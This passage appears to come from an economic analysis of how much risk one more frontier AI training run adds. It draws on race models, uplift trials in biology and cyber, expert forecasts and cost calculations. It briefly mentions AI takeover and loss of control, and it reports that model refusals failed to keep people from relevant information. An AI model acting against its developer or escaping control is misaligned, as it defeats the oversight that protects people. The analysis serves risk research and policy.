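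Lashkari suggests a more cautious method that economists use when they can't settle on one probability. The decision-maker lists the credible probabilities, works out how each policy would do under the one least favourable to it, and picks the policy with the best of these results. This avoids averaging incompatible guesses but gives the highest probability on the list a very large influence on the choice. Including Williams's 70% could lead to a ban on frontier training, while leaving it out might lead to a much milder policy.

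### Total risk and added risk

Even a reliable estimate of the total risk would not show how much additional development changes it. Among these surveys, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to measuring a change in risk. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over a five-year horizon, first with business as usual and then with practical safety measures in place. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome with business as usual, but only five with the safety measures.

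The comparison covers a package of measures rather than one developer's decision. Its threshold for a catastrophe is also much lower, at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. At $10 million a life, a million deaths cost $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold, so even within this study the probability of a catastrophe can't be matched to a single money value.

Most estimates come without stated assumptions about what governments and developers will do. Another comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contrasts this with asteroids, where an analyst can calculate the risk if nobody acts and then how much a defence would reduce it. Climate scientists can also project emissions without any climate policy. AI has no clear baseline without safety work, because companies would work on control simply to meet customers' demand for systems that do as they are told.

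Two forecasters can give the same answer in a survey and still disagree about the cost of a policy decision. Suppose both put the risk of extinction from AI at 1%. One believes that unregulated AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone but is 95% sure that governments will prevent it. The other thinks the chance is 1% whatever governments do. If a government then abandons its plans to regulate, the first forecaster's estimate rises to 20% and the second's stays at 1%. With American lives valued at $3.4 quadrillion in total, their estimates of the cost of that decision differ by about $650 trillion.

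The risk added by one more training run can differ greatly from the average risk per run. If the total risk is 1% and there will be 1,000 frontier runs, the average is one in 100,000 per run. But the next run may add almost nothing if a rival is about to train an equivalent model, or far more than the average if it produces the first model that people cannot control.

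## How much risk does one more training run add?

The risk that one more training run adds depends on how steeply risk rises with compute and on what other developers would do if the run never happened. Nobody has measured either, and economic models differ even on whether faster progress raises or lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

### Three shapes of risk

Suppose, as an invented example, that the largest run so far used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and that ten more follow, each twice the size of the one before. The first uses 10^27 FLOP and the tenth 5.12 × 10^29. Suppose also that together they raise the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. At Jones's figure of $10 million per life, the deaths of all Americans would cost $3.4 quadrillion, so the ten runs have an expected cost of $34 trillion, or $3.4 trillion each on average. They use about 10^30 FLOP in total, so the average cost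 is $33 per 10^18 FLOP.

The marginal cost depends on which runs add the risk. If risk rises linearly with compute, every FLOP adds the same amount. If the curve flattens, later FLOP add less. In the version used here, each doubling of the frontier adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, so every run adds the same amount even though it uses twice as much compute as the last. If there is a threshold, the first run large enough to produce some dangerous capability adds all the risk. In the table, the threshold is 10^29 FLOP, and the eighth run is the first to exceed it.

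| Shape | Cost of the first run | Cost of the eighth run | Cost of the tenth run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $33 billion | $4.3 trillion | $17 trillion |
| Flattening curve | $3.4 trillion | $3.4 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Threshold at 10^29 FLOP | $0 | $34 trillion | $0 |

Only on the straight line does the marginal cost per FLOP equal the average. On the flattening curve, the first run costs $3,400 for every 10^18 FLOP, about 100 times the average, and the tenth costs $6.60, about a fifth of it. A government that charged the average rate would bill the first developer $33 billion for $3.4 trillion of expected harm, then bill the tenth $17 trillion for the same harm. (That is before allowing for the steady growth in what a FLOP can do.)

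Someone who is sure that a threshold exists, but thinks it equally likely to lie in any of the ten doublings, should initially expect each run to add 0.1 percentage points of risk, the same as on the flattening curve. The two estimates diverge as runs pass without crossing the threshold. If tests show that the first five runs did not cross it, it must lie in one of the other five, and the expected cost of the sixth run doubles to $6.8 trillion. A good safety record would therefore make the next run look more dangerous.

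Published work contains several shapes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a case in which the yearly chance of extinction climbs towards a ceiling as consumption grows:

yearly chance = ceiling × (1 − e^(−k × (C − 1)))

where C is consumption relative to its starting level and k sets how fast the curve flattens. With k at 1, the first doubling of consumption takes the risk 63% of the way to the ceiling, the second adds another 32%, and the third adds 5%. The variable is consumption, so the formula gives no slope for compute. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, caused by a single event, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller AI harms weaken society until some outside shock causes a collapse. A threshold suits the decisive kind. For the accumulative kind, a gradual curve is a better description, at least until the collapse is near,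 and runs well behind the frontier can add to the risk.

### A run that a rival would have made anyway

The costs in the table compare each run with a world in which nobody makes it. Suppose instead that a rival would have made the first run three months later, with the same safeguards and the same 0.1 percentage points of risk. The first developer then only brings the expected loss forward. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a loss three months later counts for about 0.5% less, so the cost of the run is

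$3.4 trillion × (1 − 1 / 1.02^0.25) ≈ $17 billion

which is 200 times less than before. Counting years of life gives a similar answer. If 340 million Americans each lose three months at $250,000 a year, the loss is $21 trillion, and 0.1% of that is $21 billion. The result isn't very sensitive to the length of the head start either. With a five-year lead the cost would be about $320 billion, and the lead would have to reach 35 years before the cost was half of the original $3.4 trillion.

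The $17 billion estimate is very sensitive to whether the rival would really have gone ahead. If there is a 10% chance that the rival would have given up or run out of money, the first run has a 10% chance of adding the full $3.4 trillion. The expected cost is then about $355 billion, nearly all of it from that 10% chance. Even a 0.5% chance would add about $17 billion, as much as the three months do. A developer that says "someone else would have done it" therefore needs to be almost certain of that before using the $17 billion figure.

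The calculation also assumes that the world learns nothing useful in three months. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the value of such delays using a mathematical model of three competing developers. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which lasts 18 months at full speed. In the model, safety knowledge builds up over time and makes every later system less dangerous. In the baseline, the chance of catastrophe over the period is 75%, and a further month of delay removes about 6% of the total danger. The proportion is about the same in a milder version with a 25% chance of catastrophe.

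If three months had the same proportional effect in the ten-run example, the rival's later run would carry about 0.017 percentage points less risk. Going first would then cost nearly $600 billion, mostly because of lost safety research. But the 6% is an assumption, because Gan fitted the speed of safety learning to a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Delay also adds risk in the same model, because people spend longer living with systems that are already dangerous. Cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, is 139 percentage points in the baseline. At full speed, another month of safety knowledge lowers it by 10.8 points, and another month of exposure raises it by 2.6. If the exposure period lasts nine months instead of 18, with the same overall risk, another month of exposure adds 6.4 points. If safety research produces no new knowledge, only the exposure effect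 remains, and going first makes everyone slightly safer.

The $17 billion would also be too low if the run makes rivals hurry. If it moves the nine later runs forward by three months as well, each adds roughly another $17 billion, for a total of about $170 billion. If the hurry also makes developers less careful, so that each of the nine later runs adds 0.11 percentage points of risk instead of 0.10, the extra cost is about $3 trillion, nearly as much as the original $3.4 trillion.

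### The first developer and those who follow

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Sammet and Wale propose taxing training in proportion to the number of parameters in a model multiplied by the amount of training data. They present this as a corrective tax, like a carbon tax. In their example, they set the rate so that ChatGPT's developer would have owed $1 billion, while the developer of a small model that detects skin cancer would owe very little.

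A commenter objects to the comparison with carbon. A thousand motorists do a thousand times the harm of one, but in the commenter's view, the first company to train a new generation of model adds a large risk by advancing the frontier, and each company that later builds something similar or weaker adds less. The commenter argues that once GPT-5 is out, charging $1 billion to train another ChatGPT makes no difference to existential risk. The commenter suggests taxing only models with at least 30% as many parameters as the leading one, in proportion to the excess.

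On the flattening curve above, an eleventh run no larger than the tenth would add no risk, but at the average rate it would be charged another $17 trillion. The suggested levy relies on parameter counts, which are a poor guide to capability because small models keep catching up with older large ones. The commenter also admits that the argument rests on an intuition that risk depends mainly on a model's size relative to the state of the art.

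That intuition leaves out how carefully each developer works. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide their computing between making a system more capable and making it safer. The paper considers two alternative assumptions, that every developer can independently cause a disaster or that only the winner of the race can.

Suppose a leader has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and a careless follower with a third of the leader's performance has a 5% chance. If either can cause one, the total risk is 5.95%, and most of it comes from the follower. If only the winner can, and the follower wins a quarter of the time, as it does in this model, the total is 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. An equally careful follower would add nearly one percentage point under the first assumption and nothing under the second. The commenter's objection needs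 something like the second assumption, which fits a single system taking over better than it fits misuse or theft.

A company that reproduces a capability the leading developer reached a year earlier adds little risk if it keeps the model behind the same safeguards. If it publishes the weights, it may be the first to give that capability to people whom the leader's safeguards had stopped. To estimate the added risk of misuse, an analyst should compare the new model with what those people could already get, which may not have included the most capable model in the world.

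### Pressure on the leader

A trailing firm with a perfectly safe model could still raise the risk by making the leader less cautious. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that share the risk of a disaster. The probability of disaster depends only on how far the more capable firm is above a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances, so the trailing firm adds no direct risk.

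A follower's progress can end the leader's pause. In "pacing", one pattern of behaviour the paper's model allows, the leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pauses until either safety or the follower catches up. Once the two firms are level, they pause if they are fairly close to the threshold and race if they are far above it.

When the danger is low, racing is stable but lasting restraint is not. When it is high, racing breaks down because each firm has too much to lose. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint are stable, so even an analyst who knew the technical risk exactly could not predict whether the firms would race. By contrast, in the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe harms every competitor alike, and raising the risk does not stop the race.

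Gan's model gives some idea of how large this indirect effect could be. It assumes that adding developers doesn't change the total danger if each still puts the same share of its computing into capability research. With two developers, that share is 11% and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three, the share rises to 50% and the chance to 75%. The whole increase of 22 percentage points therefore comes from competitors speeding each other up.

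Developers acting alone are less willing to delay than a joint rule would require, mainly because of the commercial prize. Under a rule for all three developers, another month of delay would be worthwhile if it cut cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A developer deciding alone would require a cut of 8.3 points. Half a point of the difference arises because the developer counts only its own third of the hazard that its speed adds. The other 7.5 points reflect its fear of losing the market. These figures are weak evidence about real companies, since Gan chose the importance of arriving first so that three developers would spend exactly half their computing on research. If arriving first mattered half as much, the chance of catastrophe would be 49%.

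Withdrawing a run lowers the risk, but only to a limited extent. If one of the three developers almost stops capability research, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If the other two didn't respond, the chance would be about 61%, so the direct effect is roughly 14 points and their response adds another four. If all three almost stopped, the chance would be 6%.

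Small changes can go either way. Near an even race, rivals slow down in response to one developer's restraint only if

prize ÷ value of the rest of the business > N × (N − 2)

where N is the number of developers. With three developers the prize has to be worth more than three times the rest of the business, and with four, more than eight times. Below that, rivals speed up, and part of the benefit from cancelling a run disappears. Gan's baseline sits exactly on the boundary, with a ratio of three. The formula leaves even the direction of the rivals' response open for a single run, which is a small change.

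Developers can also respond to safety measures by doing more research. In Gan's model, when every developer's safety effort rises from 5% to 25% of computing, racing developers increase research from 50% to the maximum of 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls, to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if the same safety effort were combined with a common limit on research.

### Dearer compute and safety effort

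A corrective charge on compute would raise its price, so it matters how developers would change their behaviour. They might train less, but they might also economise on safety. Jensen and colleagues show that the net effect depends on three numbers. In their model, a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are

s = A × (safety compute)^α × p^(−θ)

and its performance is

p = B × (performance compute)^β

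Here A and B are constants. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with computing, and θ measures how strongly greater performance reduces safety. (This θ is not the curvature of utility from earlier sections.) If a developer multiplies both kinds of computing by c, its odds of safety change by a factor of c^(α − θβ), so they improve if α > θβ and worsen if α < θβ.

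Suppose both kinds of effort scale with the square root of computing, and a developer with a 1% risk of disaster gets four times as much computing for each. If θ is 0.5, its risk falls to about 0.7%. If θ is 1.5, the risk rises to about 1.4%. A charge that reduced computing would therefore raise the risk in the first case and lower it in the second. When Jensen and colleagues let identical competitors adjust their choices to one another, they again found that more expensive computing raises safety only if θ is greater than α/β.

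Nobody has good estimates of these exponents for frontier models. The paper cites several studies to support its performance formula, but notes that there is far less research on how safety scales with computing. It presents its results as patterns found by solving the model at many chosen values, not as proofs. The model has no date of arrival, so it leaves out any benefit from having more time.

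A small discount on compute for one developer can reduce safety, but a large enough one makes that developer so dominant that it can stop worrying about rivals and spend heavily on safety. Favouring a more careful developer reliably improves safety only if it is much more careful than its rivals. If the difference is modest, the rivals may take fewer precautions to keep up, and the favoured firm may not make up for it. So one more run by the industry's most careful company could raise total risk, even if its own model is safe.

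In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), giving every firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. But the extra resources raise the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe on one side of a critical market size and lower it on the other. Above that size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

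### When faster progress lowers the total risk

The strongest challenge to treating each run as an added risk comes from the economics of growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, distinguish state risk, which comes from possessing a dangerous technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing it. State risk accumulates for as long as the world remains at a risky stage, so a run that shortens the stage could reduce it. If a stage carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year, the total risk is about 2% over 20 years and about 1% over ten.

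Faster development can lower the total risk only if later stages are safer. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed. Stopping at a risky stage doesn't help either, because the same yearly risk continues. In the paper's main simulation, today's risk is 0.1% a year and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap forward raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because the world skips a decade of risk.

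With transition risk, the result depends on the paper's ζ (zeta), the percentage by which the yearly risk rises when progress speeds up by 1%. Doubling the speed over a given stretch of progress multiplies that stretch's total risk by 2^(ζ − 1). The table shows this effect for the ten invented runs if developers complete them in half the time.

| ζ | What it means | Total risk of the ten runs | Change in expected cost |
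|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only time at each stage matters (state risk) | 0.5 points | $17 trillion lower |
| 1 | Each advance carries a fixed risk, whenever it happens | 1 point | None |
| 2 | Simultaneous advances make each other more dangerous | 2 points | $34 trillion higher |

The middle row matches the case of the rival who would have made the same run three months later, where faster development changes when the risk occurs but not its size. Jones made this assumption in his earlier work on AI, so in that model a government could reduce the risk by stopping at some level of technology but not by reaching that level more slowly. Gan's baseline resembles the bottom row, since faster development leaves less time for safety research.

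Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that societies spend more on safety as they grow richer. Risk can therefore rise and later fall as technology advances, and faster growth brings the safer period sooner. Once a society has begun making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration can lower total risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1. That result depends partly on assuming that one safety measure protects against every danger at once. They acknowledge that this assumption is reasonable for monitoring sewage for new diseases, but not for protective equipment that each laboratory has to buy separately.

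The argument also assumes that governments choose safety policy well, and the paper cites Shulman and Thornley's view that actual policy falls far short of this. An even more important assumption for a training run is that all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample in which the danger grows with technology but the protections improve only as time passes. Speeding up the technology can then reduce the chance of long-run survival from a positive number to zero. A training run advances AI first, so whether it resembles the counterexample depends on how much the resulting model also speeds up vaccines, computer security and research on controlling AI.

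In the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the rate of technological growth that minimises existential risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below this rate, faster growth involves no tradeoff between consumption and total risk. But the rate is for technology as a whole, so one more training run could still raise the risk even if technology in general is advancing below this rate.

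## What do trials, forecasts and risk models say about added risk?

Researchers have used three methods to estimate how much AI changes particular risks. They have run controlled trials in which only some participants can use a language model, asked experts how a given AI capability would change the chance of an epidemic, and built risk models that multiply the number of attackers by their success rate and the damage they do. For biological attacks, estimates of the added cost of AI range from roughly nothing to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. None of these estimates is for a single training run.

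In AI safety, this difference is called uplift, meaning how much access to AI increases a person's success at a task, usually a harmful one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that researchers who study human performance use the same word for any gain, harmful or not.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of hands-on biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers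 that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no instructions for the tasks.

Four of the people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of those with only the internet (6.6%). The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with language models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

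So few people finished that the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. By a standard calculation, it had about a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 21%. Detecting a 1.4-fold rise with the same reliability would take about 2,600 participants.

There is weaker evidence that the models helped. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks and had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. They also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. In an analysis designed after the main results were known, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a language model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

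The participants' experience may explain why the gain was small. They sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models gave usable instructions for routine work but often recommended the wrong materials for a harder task. Over the eight weeks, participants with language models came to find them less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

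Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but no one appears to have published a wet-lab trial of those models. Developers' evidence of this kind is also limited. According to Hong and colleagues, earlier hands-on studies, including one by Anthropic, were brief, had ten or fewer participants, or both.

### Better results on a computer

Novices gain much more from AI when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study of 47 people with a scientific background and some programming experience, and ten from fields such as English and philosophy. They answered biology questions or completed longer computer tasks from eight sets of tests. Scale AI, which published the results, reports that novices with language models consistently outperformed those limited to internet search, and that the models' refusals didn't appear to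 keep people from most of the relevant information.

The study is small, and some participants already had experience testing or prompting language models. The contrast with the laboratory trial is still plausible, because a person can copy a correct answer from a screen, while growing cells takes manual skill and weeks of work that one mistake can ruin.

Both studies compare a group using language models with a group using only the internet, which measures what AI as a whole adds. Researchers could measure what one more release adds to the models people already have by giving a third group an older model.

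### Forecasts with and without a capability

Trials measure success at tasks, so someone still has to judge how much a change in that success would alter the risk of a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to make this judgement. They estimated the chance that someone would, by accident or on purpose, cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

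The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. In a separate scenario where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their weights private and made their safeguards harder to bypass, and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

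The difference between 0.3% and 1.5% can be turned into dollars in three steps:

1. The capability adds 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk.
2. If each epidemic kills 100,000 people, the minimum that counts, that is 1,200 expected deaths a year.
3. At $10 million a life, the added cost is $12 billion a year.

The second step probably makes the figure much too low, because some epidemics would kill far more people. The table also uses 2.5 million deaths, the central value in a risk model described below, and the value of $1.7 million per life, which is scaled to average world income.

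| Deaths per epidemic | At $1.7 million a life | At $10 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $2 billion a year | $12 billion a year |
| 2.5 million | $51 billion a year | $300 billion a year |

All four figures exclude non-fatal illness and economic disruption. They also rest on the assumption that the capability causes the whole difference between the two forecasts. An expert told that AI will soon match top virologists may raise the estimate partly because they infer that AI is advancing quickly in general. The figures are also based on the difference between two group medians, which may not equal the median change in individual experts' estimates.

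If a rival would have released the same capability three months later with the same safeguards, a single run adds only a quarter of the $12 billion, or $3 billion.

On the same assumptions, safeguards that cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4% are worth $8.5 billion a year. With them in place, the AI capability adds only $1 billion a year to the baseline. An estimate for a real deployment therefore depends heavily on how well its safeguards work.

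### What forecasters did when the results came in

Most participants in the 2025 study expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. Tests by the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, showed that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025. Taken literally, the conditional forecast then implied a risk of 1.5%.

Later forecasters disagreed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey that the institute ran around the laboratory trial. The 77 respondents were superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, and their median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, although this question also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. They were not the same people as the earlier forecasters, and some may not have known o3's score or may have expected better safeguards.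 But the gap suggests that people react more strongly to a hypothetical capability than to one that already exists.

Before seeing the trial's results, the median respondent expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language-model group to finish. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. So forecasters had underestimated progress on written tests and then overestimated how much that progress would help in a laboratory.

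The forecasters changed their view of the danger only slightly after learning the real results. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a difference worth $1 billion a year on the assumptions above.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to consider a future trial in which 25% of people with language models succeed and only 5% of the others do. Given that result, the median forecast of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would therefore roughly double the risk and add a cost of $4 billion a year. The forecasters did not expect such a large uplift soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of the language-model group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

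### A model of lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) breaks the same kind of judgment into parts. Its model covers individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. It multiplies the number of people with the necessary skills by the share who would try each year, the chance that an attack spreads, and the deaths if it does.

He considers a future AI that, in a randomised trial, enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that also helps people produce attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory. He estimates that, without new safeguards, the number of people with the necessary skills would rise about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%. The risk grows more slowly than the number of capable people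 because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that he considers less likely to try than trained biologists.

Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, though at $10 million a life the total would be $120 billion. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave lower estimates, with a median rise of 6,000 deaths, worth $60 billion. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a web summary of the report, gives about 10,000 deaths and $120 billion, which implies a higher value per life.

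These figures are medians from Righetti's simulations, but expected cost depends on the average. The 90% range for deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year, and its upper end pulls the average up. If the results follow a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the averages are about four times the medians, and AI adds roughly 50,000 deaths a year, at a cost of $500 billion. The choice between median and average matters for policy because Righetti notes that OpenAI's safety framework uses $100 billion as its threshold for severe harm. The reviewers' median is below that threshold, while the average is five times the threshold.

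The laboratory trial, of which Righetti was a senior author, partly checks whether AI has met the first of his two tests. The difference in completion between the groups was −1.4 percentage points (95% interval about −10 to +7), so a gain of 10 points from mid-2025 models looks unlikely, at least for novices with eight weeks. But the trial used substitute tasks, and a determined attacker could take much longer.

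### A model of ransomware attacks

Risk models have more data to draw on in cybersecurity, where attacks happen every day. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models for SaferAI, a non-profit organisation. One covers ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, here from small and medium-sized companies. The yearly loss is

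attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

Murray and colleagues assume that, without AI, ten criminal groups would each make 200 attempts a year. An attack has several steps that must all succeed, and multiplying their chances of success gives a 6.4% chance that the whole attack succeeds. A successful attack costs about $0.8 million: $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 in ransom, averaged across all victims, of whom only about 30% pay.

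The second column below repeats the calculation using the most likely values for attackers who have full use of the best AI of October 2025.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 215 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% |
| Loss per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million |
| Yearly loss | $102 million | about $260 million |

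On this arithmetic, AI adds nearly $160 million a year, mostly by making each attempt more likely to succeed. But Murray and colleagues warn that combining most likely values is statistically unsound because the distributions are lopsided. When they drew 100,000 random combinations instead, the most likely yearly loss with AI was $103 million, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. The $103 million can't be compared with the $102 million loss without AI, because the latter comes from simple multiplication rather than a simulation.

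The with-AI values in the table also have a weakness, because they come from Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five different experts. Murray and colleagues recruited nine human experts for this scenario, but getting thousands of estimates from them would have taken too long. The human experts expected far larger increases in total risk, and the differences can exceed a factor of ten. They also made mistakes. One gave a with-AI value that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because they overlooked the starting point.

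In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts' answers imply that AI reduces the risk. They said that unreliable tools would slow down skilled attackers, which explains part of the reduction. The rest is a statistical artifact. Their ranges were narrower than the ones in the no-AI estimate, and removing a long upper tail lowers the average.

The ransomware figures without AI pass a rough check. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as those in the model, ransom payments worldwide would total about $600 million a year, compared with an estimated $813 million in 2024. Righetti has no comparable total for checking the figures on epidemics started by lone attackers.

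The effect of AI has no such check. The models assume that attackers can get round every safeguard, and they leave out improvements in defences. Murray and colleagues note that the likelihood and cost of rare, extreme attacks are hard to judge by intuition, and that modelling them separately would probably make the estimates more accurate. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions. A companion paper, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), adds that attackers adapt to new defences, so models built on past data quickly go out of date.

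### From a benchmark score to added risk

Developers know a new model's benchmark scores long before anyone can run an eight-week trial. To turn a higher score into a cost, an analyst needs to know how much more the higher-scoring model improves people's performance, how much that raises the risk of a disaster, and how many people can get past the safeguards.

There is almost no data on the first of these. By the spring of 2025, AI could outperform top virologists on a written test. That summer, models of about the same generation did not measurably increase the number of novices who finished the laboratory tasks. A single pair of results can't show how much the next improvement in scores would help novices. Repeating the trial with several generations of models might, but each repeat would need far more participants to detect a modest effect.

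The second rests only on judgments, which differ widely. Parry and colleagues' respondents associated a 20-point gap in laboratory success with an extra 0.4 percentage points of yearly risk. If the relation is linear and each outbreak kills 100,000 people, one point of uplift causes 20 expected deaths a year, at a cost of $200 million. In Righetti's model, a 10-point gain causes 12,000 deaths. That is 1,200 deaths per point, at a cost of $12 billion, or 60 times as much. The model's higher probability accounts for about a factor of four, and its deadlier epidemics account for the rest. Righetti's scenario also includes help with planning an attack, so laboratory skill accounts for only part of his figure.

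Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate risk directly from benchmark results, without a trial. For each factor in the ransomware model, the experts see the hardest benchmark task that an AI can solve and estimate the factor's new value. Some of the benchmarks are a poor match for the factor. No suitable test of ransom negotiation was available, so the model uses a set of security puzzles, some of them about cryptography. The human experts disagreed more about the number of attackers and the damage as the tasks became harder, so their estimates are least reliable for the most capable models. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though it could also solve all the easier ones.

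An earlier paper by the same group, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), defends the use of judgment where there are no precedents and notes that US nuclear regulators rely on it too. But nuclear engineers can test many of a reactor's parts and have decades of operating records.

The added risk from loss of control is even harder to estimate. All three methods estimate how much AI changes the chances that people will cause harm, deliberately or by accident. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that even new kinds of cyber attack would need a different approach, because there is no earlier rate to adjust. An AI that acts against its developer's wishes has no counterpart in a world without AI, so the uplift can't be expressed as a multiple of an existing rate.

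## Do the benefits to others cancel the cost?

Benefits to outsiders can cancel the harm, and if they exceed it, the right corrective tax becomes a subsidy. If the lives of everyone now alive are valued at $82 quadrillion in total, a training run that adds one in a billion to the risk of extinction has an expected cost of $82 million, which quite ordinary public benefits could outweigh. Very few benefits could outweigh the $8.2 trillion expected cost of a run that adds one in ten thousand.

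### Gains that developers do not keep

William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Competition passed most of the rest to consumers. If a developer earns $1 billion from a training run and keeps the same share, the run is worth about $45 billion, of which $44 billion goes to other people. An added extinction risk of 1 in 1.9 million would cancel that benefit to others.

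The $44 billion estimate is probably too high. Nordhaus's figure is an average across half a century of innovation, and nobody knows whether frontier AI resembles that average. Much of the benefit also goes to the developer's own customers, who aren't outsiders in the usual sense. Whether to count their gains depends on the decision being made. A small charge on use discourages only uses that were barely worth paying for, but a charge that stops a whole training run also takes away the gains of customers who would have paid much more than the price.

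If a rival would have made the same model three months later, both the benefits and the harm attributable to the first developer are smaller. If the rival's run has the same benefits and the same risk, both shrink in the same proportion, so the break-even risk does not change.

*A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), an article by the economist Brian Albrecht in the newsletter Economic Forces, gives two reasons why computing itself might deserve a subsidy. Producers learn by doing, so a company that makes the millionth AI chip may lower costs for everyone who makes or buys chips later. Computing is also a general-purpose technology, like steam or electricity. Its producers don't collect the value of inventions they never anticipated, and the improvements that users' demand pays for also benefit other people.

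Albrecht himself doubts both arguments. The learning in chips may happen almost entirely inside Nvidia, in which case it isn't external. He also distrusts claims about externalities in general, since people can assert them in either direction, and he concludes only that the case for a tax isn't obvious. In frontier AI, what rivals learn from one another's training runs also helps them build dangerous models sooner, so the same spillover should be counted as both a benefit and a cost.

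Even when benefits and harms are equal, a tax of zero may be the wrong policy. Suppose a run does $100 million of expected harm and brings outsiders $100 million of benefits, and the developer could halve the harm by spending $10 million on safeguards. With no tax and no subsidy, the developer has no reason to spend the money. If the government charges for the harm and pays for the benefits separately, the safeguards reduce the developer's charge by $50 million. Subtracting the harm from the benefits gives the right answer about whether the run should happen, but not about how carefully it should be done.

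### Lives saved and other dangers avoided

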